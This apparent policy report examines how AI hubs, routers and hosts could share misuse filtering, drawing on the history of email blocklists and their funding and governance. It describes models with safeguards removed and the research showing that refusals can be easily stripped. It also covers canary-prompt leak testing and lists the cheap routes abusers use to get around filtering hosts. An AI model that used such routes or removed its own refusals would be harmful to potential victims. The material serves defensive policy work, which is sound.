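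### What hubs remove, and the case for leaving models up

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it took down a model whose name indicated it was for offensive cyber operations. But the same uploader's other altered models stayed up, as did several that other people advertised for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why.

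A rule about what a model is "designed" for is hard to apply, because an uploader can change the description without changing the weights. Testing the models wouldn't show their purpose either, because a security researcher and a criminal may both want an altered model that answers everything.

People who make these models argue that removing safeguards doesn't imply malicious use. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it just turns a model into "an answering machine". The developer also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the article. No published figures appear to confirm or refute this. Some legitimate demand does exist, since Hugging Face's own investigators needed a model that would analyse malicious code after the break-in that summer. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity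 expert at the University of Surrey, criticises the free distribution of altered models but accepts that they help professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi takes a position in between. In 2024 he and his colleagues showed that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request, which made refusals much easier to remove. He would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

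The makers' argument is a good reason not to treat everyone who downloads an altered model as a criminal, but a weaker reason for a hub to offer these models as freely as any others. Stokel-Walker notes that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that distributing the altered models on a mass scale is different. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has made the question of whether hubs should offer them so freely more pressing.

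Hubs can restrict altered models without deleting them. One of the altered models still on Hugging Face requires users to accept conditions before downloading it. A hub could require this for all altered models, leave them out of its search results, or decline to run them on its own service. None of these measures would stop someone who already knows which model to look for.

### How mailbox providers pressed senders

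Email shows that large companies can change the behaviour of many independent operators. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced rules for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to their users. Morby (2026), in *Email Deliverability*, calls them the biggest change of their kind in more than a decade. The main requirements, listed in Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, took effect in February 2024. Bulk senders must authenticate their mail (prove that it comes from the stated domain), avoid sending unwanted mail, and make it easy to unsubscribe. They must also keep their spam rate below 0.3%.

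Google introduced the penalties gradually. At first, senders who broke the rules got temporary errors on a small portion of their messages, with codes to help them find the fault, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. Google planned to start rejecting such mail in April 2024 and stepped up enforcement again in November 2025.

The measured effect was large. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google figures showing 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024. If both figures use the same baseline, about 140 billion still arrived. The number of bulk senders following good security practice rose by 50%. An earlier, simpler authentication rule had cut unauthenticated messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy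 inbox*.

These figures come from the company that made the rules and from Valimail, which sells authentication services. The figures measure whether senders complied, not whether people received less spam. A spammer can buy a new domain and authenticate it correctly. Still, authentication makes it harder to send mail under someone else's name, so blocklists and reputation scores can be tied more reliably to the actual sender.

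The method suits email because a company that wants to reach Gmail users has to send its messages through Gmail, whereas an abuser who wants help from a model needs only one willing host. Mailbox providers also act for the people who would otherwise receive the spam and who want protection from it. When someone uses a model to write ransomware, the host's customer is the abuser, and the victim has no relationship with the host or the router. No company in the AI supply chain has both a mailbox provider's control over access and its motive to protect the people who would be harmed.

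### OpenRouter and the planted credentials

The nearest thing to the bulk-sender rules so far is what OpenRouter did in November 2026. It acted on research by the security company Dragos, which Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, published on 19 November. The research tested whether anyone was reading prompts that should have stayed private. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, describes how it worked:

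1. From July to November, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services.
2. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, such as keys to an empty Amazon cloud account.
3. Dragos watched for anyone who opened a link or tried a key.
4. Because every link and key was unique, any use of one identified the exact prompt that someone had read.

Attackers were stealing data from three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and tested some of the keys within hours. Some of the prompts stolen from the other two hosts had carried a "zero data retention" (ZDR) flag, meaning the host was asked not to store them.

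Other leaks involved no break-in. Some individual resellers in an inference marketplace had logged their customers' prompts and tried the credentials they found. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them, including links in ZDR requests. The MiniMax case matters for abuse prevention in particular because a security system overrode a privacy setting. Shared filters that scan prompts for malicious links could easily do the same.

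OpenRouter announced its response on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It dropped three hosts and removed 125 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular host) from its ZDR category, some only as a precaution. It is also adapting Dragos's test to run continuously, and hosts must provide assurances and pass validation before their endpoints can return to the category.

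Continuous testing is worthwhile because a single round can miss leaks. If a host leaked one prompt in 1,000 at random, 2,000 planted prompts would have an 86% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). But prompts planted the next day would not detect a thief who took everything for two hours and then stopped.

This enforcement concerned data handling, not misuse, but it shows that a router can set conditions and act on them quickly. OpenRouter offers more than 600 models from over 80 hosts (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*), so losing its traffic is a threat to a small host. Its influence may be growing, since it announced on 16 November that it now powers inference on Hugging Face.

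A router could test for misuse filtering more simply than Dragos tested for leaks, because it can see the result in the host's reply. With 200 harmful test prompts, a host that catches 80% would score between about 74% and 86% in 95% of tests, so the router could easily distinguish it from a host that catches 50%. The test would also need harmless prompts, or hosts could pass by refusing everything. The prompts would have to look like ordinary traffic, so that hosts couldn't filter only the tests.

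The router can run a classifier itself on requests that pass through it, though, so it doesn't strictly need hosts to filter those. Pressing hosts to filter helps mainly with customers who go to them directly. To cover those customers, the router would have to list only hosts that filter all their traffic, and check by opening ordinary accounts with each host.

The bigger obstacle is that hosts have little commercial incentive to filter misuse. OpenRouter had a commercial reason to act on privacy, because customers who ask for it may leave a router that fails to provide it. Most customers will never notice good misuse filtering, only the harmless requests it blocks. Public criticism, legal risk or a large business customer could give hosts a stronger incentive, but there's little sign of that yet.

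Dropping a host also has limited effect if nobody else hears about it. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not said which three hosts it dropped, so other routers and direct customers couldn't act on its findings. OpenRouter may have had legal reasons for caution, since blocklists have led to lawsuits.

### Cloud companies and default settings

Cloud companies control the machines that many deployers rent, including a large share of the open Ollama servers in the scans. They usually can't read customers' prompts, and probably shouldn't, but they could disconnect open servers whose owners ignore a warning. This would remove some of the free, unfiltered access to models without requiring anyone to classify prompts.

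The makers of serving software can reach even more deployers by changing a default. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, has already made such a change. Before version 2.6, loading a model file could run any code hidden in it. PyTorch now accepts only data and other safe types by default, as Hive Security explains. Users can still choose the old behaviour, but those who never look at the setting are safer.

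A mistake in a default reaches just as many people. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, describes a bug in a library that loads models from Hugging Face. The library asked users whether they trusted a model's extra code, but saved the code to their disk even if they said no.

A good first default for an AI server would be to require a password whenever the owner opens it to the internet. This takes almost no computing power and would have kept strangers off many of the open servers in the scans. Turning on a safety classifier by default is harder to justify to users, because it takes memory, slows responses and sometimes blocks harmless requests, and many would switch it off. They might leave a small classifier on for longer if it only recorded what it flagged, but it would prevent less misuse.

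New defaults would mostly reach new installations, because owners of open Ollama servers rarely upgrade old ones.

OpenRouter's API by default allows hosts that may store prompts, and customers have to change a setting to exclude them. A router could similarly send requests only to hosts that pass its misuse tests unless the customer chooses otherwise. Hosts that failed the tests would then lose business without being banned.

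### What the law requires

Few laws require a host to filter, and China's come closest. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal use to take steps such as warning or cutting off the user, keep records, and tell the authorities. Under Article 11, the provider may not unlawfully keep input and usage records that identify a user, or unlawfully give users' records to others. A Chinese host therefore needs a lawful basis to warn another host about an abuser it discovers. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China.

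The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that store other people's content to accept reports of illegal material and decide what to do about them. A model hub probably falls under this rule, but it's less clear when an altered model would itself be illegal content. The Act also doesn't allow governments to impose a general duty to monitor. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of, but not to search for it.

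Recent US debate has been about which models people may use, not what hosts must filter. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary had raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese developers of open-weight models. Sanctions could force American hosts to stop serving some models, but wouldn't require them to filter the rest. The US government's AI safety review excludes open-weight models, according to クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a Japanese technology column.

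### When moving abusers still helps

An abuser turned away by every filtering host has several alternatives:

| Alternative | Cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A host that sells access to altered models | $20 a month at one service | Finding the host and paying it, which may leave a record |
| A stranger's open server | Nothing | Many disappear within days |
| An altered model on a computer the abuser already owns | Nothing | The computer may run only small models |
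| A dedicated machine | $6,950 for the cheapest complete one that Dragos lists | Money and some technical skill |

None of these is a serious barrier to a determined person. The dedicated machine costs as much as 29 years of the subscription, so people who buy one probably care more about privacy and control than about saving money.

Even small obstacles may stop people who act on impulse. A teenager who wants a fake nude image of a classmate might give up after several services refuse, while a professional fraudster will keep looking. If filters turn away 1,000 abusers, and 700 give up while 300 move elsewhere, the number of abusers falls by 70%. But if those 300 caused 95% of the harm, the harm falls by only 5%. No published study appears to measure either share for AI misuse, so both optimistic and pessimistic claims about displacement are mostly guesses.

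Higher costs should have some effect on attackers who work in bulk. In its warning, the NCSC attributed part of the autumn's rise in attacks to tools that had made attacking cheaper, which suggests that some attackers would do less if their costs rose again. The effect would be small while a monthly subscription to an altered model costs about as much as a takeaway meal.

Delaying an attacker helps more when potential victims can use the time to protect themselves. If a software flaw becomes public on Monday and half of the affected companies have fixed it by Wednesday, an attacker who loses two days looking for a usable model has half as many targets. Delay does little against a fraud that has no deadline.

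Shared filtering offers essentially no protection against a capable group with its own hardware. No other deployer sees the group's prompts, so none can classify or report them. The group becomes easier to act against only if it starts selling access to others. It then needs customers, a way to take payments and probably rented servers. The payment and hosting companies can't filter its prompts, but they can act on a report.

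## Funding, control and capture

Someone has to keep the shared lists and classifiers up to date for the deployers who take part. This costs money every month, and whoever funds or does the work gains influence, even if every deployer is free to ignore the results. Capture means that one member, funder or interest has gained enough influence to run a shared system for its own benefit and to the detriment of the others. Several shared filters that began decentralised later became centralised, often because volunteers ran out of money or users kept choosing the same supplier.

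### When volunteers run out of money

The Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS) started as a non-profit that anyone could query for free. In 2001 it began to require a subscription because voluntary support had brought in too little money. To subscribe, administrators had to find a well-hidden page and send a fax. Mail servers without a subscription still got replies, but every address came back as not listed, so administrators who missed the news lost the protection without seeing an error.

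In 2004 MAPS became part of Kelkea, which MAPS co-founder Dave Rand ran, and in June 2005 the security company Trend Micro bought Kelkea. Trend Micro automated the sign-up and gave subscribers their own allowlists, so the service improved for people who paid. But one company could now reprice or discontinue a list that two engineers had started for their own use.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) identifies eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to share, including clear limits on who may use the resource and a reasonable match between what users take and what they contribute. MAPS had neither before 2001. The comparison is imperfect because looking up an address doesn't use up the list the way fishing uses up fish, though the maintainers' time and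 money do run out.

IFTAS, which supports Mastodon moderators, also struggled to fund its services. *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work* reports that the organisation had raised over $400,000 in 18 months, but that its 2024 appeals to foundations, companies and users brought in just under $10,000, plus about $400 a month in recurring donations. Its director had never taken a salary. Its most expensive service, which detected and reported child sexual abuse material, needed more than $60,000 a year for basic technology alone. A year of recurring donations would have covered about one month of that.

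On 3 March 2025, IFTAS announced that it was ending the detection service, its Bluesky labeller and FediCheck, the program that applied its blocklists automatically. FediCheck stayed online in read-only mode. The organisation's discussion forum closed that October.

Funders told IFTAS's director that the work was vital but didn't match their current goals. IFTAS also said there were fewer and fewer companies whose money it would accept. Turning down money protects independence, but IFTAS then had too little to keep its services running. Whoever runs a shared AI filter would probably face the same choice, because the companies most able to pay for it also sell models, chips or hosting.

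### Charging the people on the list

A list can also raise money from the people it blocks. SORBS, the spam list that Michelle Sullivan founded in 2001, used to ask for $50 before it would remove some entries. The money went to a charity or legal defence fund that SORBS had approved, so SORBS did not profit directly. UCEPROTECT, another spam list, sells faster removal, though its entries expire for free about a week after the abuse stops. Its broadest level can cover every address belonging to an internet provider, including those of customers who have done nothing wrong.

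A removal fee can pay for the time spent reviewing requests and discourage spammers from asking repeatedly, and nobody has to pay UCEPROTECT if they are willing to wait. But a fee can also make wrong entries more profitable than correct ones. Suppose a list charges $50, and 2% of spammers pay because most can just move to another address. Legitimate businesses can't move as easily, so suppose 20% of them pay. A thousand correct entries then earn the list $1,000, while a thousand wrong ones earn $10,000. Even an honest operator might put off fixing a careless rule because it brings in money.

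Charging people for removal would be worse on a list of AI users than on an email blocklist, because a person who can't open an account at any major host may pay $50 without asking whether the entry was correct. RFC 6471, the code of practice for email blocklists, forbids removal fees, and AI deployers should adopt the same rule.

After the University of Queensland stopped hosting SORBS in 2009, the software company GFI bought it, and the email security company Proofpoint took it over in 2011. Proofpoint closed it in June 2024, citing factors that affected its "sustainability". heise online called the reasons vague. In her closing message, *SORBS is gone*, Sullivan wrote that Proofpoint was making her redundant, with 30 June as her last day, and thanked the company for keeping the list going for 13 years.

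Corporate ownership kept a free list running for longer than donations might have, but the list's users had no say in when it ended, and Proofpoint didn't recommend a replacement.

### The largest members set the terms

Sharing can also extend the rules of large members to small ones. The legal scholar evelyn douek made this argument in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), an essay about GIFCT, a forum whose members share fingerprints of terrorist material. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up the forum under government pressure.

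Douek uses "content cartel" to mean an arrangement in which platforms cooperate to remove material or people without adequate outside oversight. Small platforms lack the resources to develop their own rules or review every match, so they adopt the judgements of large ones. A decision that would have applied to one website then applies to many. It also looks more legitimate than it is, because 20 platforms removing the same video look like 20 independent judgements. Outsiders can't check the decision, since the shared database contains fingerprints that nobody can turn back into images.

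She argues that cooperation between platforms concentrates power over speech and so needs transparency and independent review from the start. She doesn't conclude that platforms should stop cooperating, and she thinks the benefits are clear for some material, especially images of child abuse.

GIFCT usually answers this kind of criticism by saying that members decide for themselves what to do about a match. It has also changed a good deal. It became an independent organisation with its own director in 2020, and gained an advisory committee of governments, academics and civil society groups. It commissioned the consultancy BSR to write a human rights assessment, which appeared in 2021. It now publishes figures on its database and lets members dispute one another's entries.

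These reforms answer only part of the objection. Advisers can recommend but not decide, and company representatives held the seats on the board that oversaw GIFCT's budget. Members other than the uploader have commented on only about 2% of the fingerprints. GIFCT members are formally free to ignore a match, but a platform with nobody to review matches can make little use of that freedom. A two-person model host that received its rules from OpenAI or Google would have the same problem.

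### When users choose the same supplier

Even without a dominant founder, most users may choose the same supplier because it is good. In the 2008 comparison of spam lists, Spamhaus caught nearly as much spam as its closest rival, with about a quarter of the false positives. A careful administrator who could use only one list would have picked Spamhaus. If thousands of administrators make the same choice, one organisation's mistakes affect them all.

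Spamhaus funds itself mainly by selling its blocklist data to larger users through a commercial arm, while small, non-commercial users can query the lists for free. This is a better incentive than removal fees, because paying users can leave if the lists block too much legitimate mail. But it also gives Spamhaus a reason to control access. In 2024 it warned users that unless they made minor changes to their settings, their servers might block all of their email or none of it after 26 September. Its later restrictions on Microsoft's and Oracle's networks had a similar effect. None of this amounts to capture, but users depend on Spamhaus because their servers may fail if it changes its terms.

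Email hosting has also become concentrated. Organisations once mostly ran their own mail servers. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) mapped domains to their mail providers and found that a handful of companies had a dominant role, which had grown over the previous four years. Google and Microsoft, the largest, see enough mail to build their own filters. The remaining small operators need shared lists more than ever but have less influence over them.

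The same could happen to AI deployers. A large host or router sees enough abuse to train a private classifier, so it loses little by leaving a shared system, but the other members would lose most of the reports. It can therefore ask for favourable rules in return for staying, even without a formal veto.

### ROOST and the Open Secure AI Alliance

ROOST, the non-profit that distributes open safety tools, depends heavily on technology companies. Its founding partners included Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, along with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations. They committed more than $27 million for its first four years, or almost $7 million a year. IFTAS, by comparison, raised at most about $270,000 a year and could not pay engineers to maintain its tools. ROOST can, but ROOST will need new money by about 2029.

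Some of ROOST's main tools also come from its funders. Discord donated Osprey, and OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard. François says ROOST has a Technical Design Committee drawn from across the field to guide its architecture and standards. There's no public sign that funders have misused their position. A subtler risk is that ROOST will put most of its effort into problems that small deployers share with Discord and OpenAI, and less into problems that only small deployers have, such as running a classifier on an old graphics card.

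Nvidia played a larger part in the Open Secure AI Alliance. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Nvidia assembled nearly 40 companies for the launch on 27 July, but that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent. Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, said that the major developers needed to be "at the table". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security thought that many such initiatives were trying to set standards before governments did.

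Nvidia transferred the Alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September. According to The Stack's *Nvidia moves Open Security Alliance to Linux Foundation*, OpenAI and Anthropic were still not members. The move makes it harder for Nvidia to set the Alliance's direction alone, but it doesn't remove the influence of money. Linux Foundation projects commonly give the highest-paying members their own seats on a governing board, while members in cheaper tiers elect a few shared representatives. A separate committee of contributors usually makes technical decisions, which helps members who can spare engineers.

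The draft of SAFE, the Alliance's proposed system for sharing incident reports, recommends that no single vendor or industry segment control its findings. The Linux Foundation also says SAFE's governance should be independent and represent the whole field. These principles are good, but they don't yet specify how many votes a company gets or who chooses the reviewers. Nvidia and Hugging Face, two of the draft's five named contributors, may soon be one company.

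On 3 September, the day after the handover, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), put the price at $12.93 billion and said the site had more than 18 million users and 3 million models. The purchase isn't complete, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nvidia still expected to finish it in the first half of 2027. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) said the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia would control a key distribution point for AI.

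Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. Those promises address the most obvious commercial concern, but they don't cover who will decide which altered models to remove or how the site will rank safety classifiers. The ranking matters because Nvidia makes its own classifiers, and many deployers would probably download whichever one appeared first. A competitor also couldn't easily enforce a promise made in a blog post unless a regulator made it a condition of the purchase.

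The missing developers may build their own centre. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Two rival groups would be a check on each other, but small deployers might have to support two report formats and would have little say in either group. ROOST could link the two groups, since Google and OpenAI are among its founders and Hugging Face has already worked with it.

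### Governments and lawful speech

A government that wants a thousand independent hosts to refuse a topic has to persuade or compel each of them. If those hosts share a list, it may need to influence only the list's operator.

In Finland, for example, the police kept a secret list of child abuse sites for internet providers to block. Matti Nikki, a programmer who opposed the system, published many of the blocked addresses and argued that most contained legal material. In 2008 the police added his own site to the list because, they said, it linked to illegal pages. Finland's highest administrative court ruled in their favor in 2013. Even if the court was right about the links, customers of the participating providers also lost access to Nikki's criticism of the system.

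Governments can also report material carelessly. In 2019 the Internet Archive, a digital library, said a French police unit had sent it notices wrongly identifying more than 550 of its web addresses as terrorist propaganda. The addresses included academic articles and pages that gave access to huge general collections. The Archive's staff could open the pages and see the mistakes, but members of a fingerprint database couldn't have done so, and many would have blocked the material automatically.

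Safety classifiers can reflect political judgements. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category called "Politically Sensitive Topics", which Alibaba defines as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has a narrower category for false information about elections. In both cases, the classifier's training examples determine which claims count as false, and a deployer in Brazil or Kenya can't inspect them. But both classifiers report the category of each alarm, so deployers can ignore alarms in a political category and keep the rest.

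Deployers can adopt the same approach for lists. Each entry should show whether a government requested it and under which law, and software outside the requesting country should reject government-requested entries by default. This won't help if the operator is under a secret order, or if the government submits reports through an ordinary member. The safest course for lawful political speech is to have no shared category.

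### Leaving with the data

If members can copy a shared system and restart it elsewhere, the operator has less power to impose bad terms. Other people built replacements for ORBS from copies of its data, which shows that this can work. SORBS users could not do this after Proofpoint emptied the list. IFTAS published FediCheck's code when it closed the service, and a former contributor had offered to publish an older copy in case the current version didn't come out in time.

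How much a copy is worth depends on what it contains:

| Shared resource | What departing members can take | How long it stays useful without the old operator |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with open weights | All of it | Months or longer, until abusers find enough ways around it |
| Written policies and test prompts | All of it, if the licence allows | Months or longer |
| List of altered model files | All of it | Indefinitely for known files, but with no new entries |
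| List of network addresses | A copy | A day or two |
| List of customers | Perhaps nothing, for privacy reasons | A few weeks at most |

Rules that protect users also limit members' right to leave and take the shared data to a new operator. If entries expire after two days, a copied list will be empty within two days. A new operator also has no automatic right to personal data that members gave to the old one. IFTAS refused on principle to share the personal data and conversations in its forum, so it could only keep the forum running or close it.

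Members need to be able to redirect their live reports to a new operator. Suppose 100 hosts send reports to one operator. If their software uses a common format and lets them change the destination in a single setting, they can move in an afternoon, and the new operator's list will fill up within days. If each host has to write new software, most will stay. Members should test the move once a year. They should also own the list's domain name jointly, so that a departing operator can't sell it.

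### Several competing lists

Competition kept email blocklists in check to some extent. They all used the same kind of lookup, so administrators could add or remove one by editing a line in a mail server's settings. If a list blocked too much legitimate mail, administrators received complaints and could drop it within minutes. This probably explains why UCEPROTECT's broadest level has had limited influence on large mailbox providers despite listing so many addresses.

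But the freedom to choose a list doesn't ensure that people choose different ones. On Bluesky, two thirds of subscribers to shared blocklists followed the 100 most popular ones. Combined lists can also centralise control again. In July 2026 IFTAS introduced an "Omnibus" file that merges the 51% version of CARIAD with two lists that its own staff maintain. An administrator with little time will reasonably choose the single file, and so accept IFTAS's judgement.

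Competition also works badly when the people who choose a list don't suffer from its mistakes. A business that loses an important email complains to its mail provider, but a customer turned away by a model host at sign-up usually just leaves, so the host may never learn that the list was wrong. If the host let in a random 1% of listed customers under closer supervision, it could measure how many caused trouble. With 2,000 listed applicants a year, it would admit 20, which is enough to detect a list that is wrong half the time but too few to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one.

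### Who gets a vote

Some matters, such as the criteria for a listing, need a collective decision. Ostrom found that lasting institutions generally let most people affected by the rules take part in changing them. That is harder for filters than for the fisheries she studied, because the people who suffer most from a bad rule are users and customers, who aren't members of the group. Reserving some seats for their representatives would help.

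It is hard to decide how to weight deployers' votes. Suppose 1,000 deployers share a list. Three large hosts each handle 20% of the traffic, and the other 997 share the remaining 40%. Weighting votes by traffic would give the three hosts a majority. If each deployer had one vote instead, someone could gain a majority by registering 1,001 fake deployers that handle no traffic.

| Rule for changing the criteria | Can the three large hosts pass a change alone? | Can the 997 small ones? | Can the 1,001 fakes? |
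|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of deployers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority by traffic | Yes | No | No |
| Both majorities | No | No | No |

Requiring a majority of both members and traffic looks best, but the three large hosts could still reach both by combining their traffic with votes from fake members. If the group had 1,000 members, including the hosts, they would need 995 fakes to hold 998 of the 1,995 votes, which would cost only $9,950 at $10 per registration. A $1,000 deposit would raise the cost to almost $1 million but keep out most hobbyists, so it may be better to have everyone vouched for by the same member share one vote.

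Companies with the same owner should also share one vote. Without that rule, Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would give Nvidia two votes in any group that included both companies. Double majorities are slow, so they suit changes to the rules but not daily entries. The group also needs to agree beforehand on who may act in an emergency.

### A public record of changes

Members need to notice a change to the list before they can object to it, so a public log would record every change, with the time, the category and the rule behind it. Each new batch of records would include a hash of the previous batch. If the operator later altered an old record, every hash after it would change, and anyone who had saved one of the original hashes could prove the alteration.

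Web browsers already depend on similar logs. Browsers check certificates, which are digital documents that many different companies issue to vouch for a website's identity. In 2015, public logs revealed that Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without Google's permission. Google demanded an investigation, more problems emerged, and by late 2018 its Chrome browser had stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates. The log exposed the first problem, but it led to change because Google controlled a browser and could refuse the certificates. A log for a shared filter is similarly of little use unless members can leave or vote.

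A log of customers needs more protection, because an ordinary hash doesn't hide a phone number. The operator could add a new long random number to each entry before hashing it, and publish only the hash. Nobody could guess the entry without that number. If the customer later appealed, the operator would reveal the number to them and a reviewer, who could then confirm what the entry contained and when it appeared. Entries about hosts and model files don't need this protection, so the operator can publish them in full.

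If a list's operator chooses never to add certain hosts, such as those that belong to its largest funder, even a complete log will contain no record of the omission. To find missing entries, independent testers would have to apply the published criteria to a sample of hosts, including the funder's.

### Public and pooled money

Public money would let a list serve deployers who can't pay, but dependence on a single government is risky. The CVE list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a standard number, relies on a US government contract. In April 2025 the government extended that contract only hours before it would have lapsed. Security teams around the world used the list, but few of them had any say in the decision. Governments would be more tempted to attach political conditions to a filter for what people may ask an AI model than to a list of software flaws.

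Membership fees have a better record. The Internet Watch Foundation, which maintains fingerprints of child abuse images, has operated since 1996 and gets much of its income from member companies, with larger ones paying more. This fits Ostrom's condition that contributions should roughly match benefits. This work is easier to fund than most, though, because members agree on what to list and few would want to be seen refusing to pay.

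Suppose the 1,000 deployers in the earlier example need $60,000 a year, about what IFTAS gave as the basic technology cost of its detection service. If they pay in proportion to traffic, the three large hosts pay $12,000 each and the others about $24 each. Each large host would then supply a fifth of the budget, so its threat to leave would be serious. Capping every member's share at 10% would lower the large hosts' payments to $6,000 each and raise the others' to about $42, making small deployers much less dependent on the large hosts for about $18 more a year each.

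Funding a shared service through pooled fees is much harder once people have to review content. IFTAS budgeted $1.2 million for its 2025/2026 plan, largely because of legal advice and content review. Under the same cap, raising that amount would require about $840 from every small deployer, and most would leave. Pooled fees could therefore plausibly support a classifier, a set of policies or a list of altered model files. A list of people that needs staff to handle appeals would have to depend on a few large funders or a government, and such a list would do the most harm if one of them controlled it.
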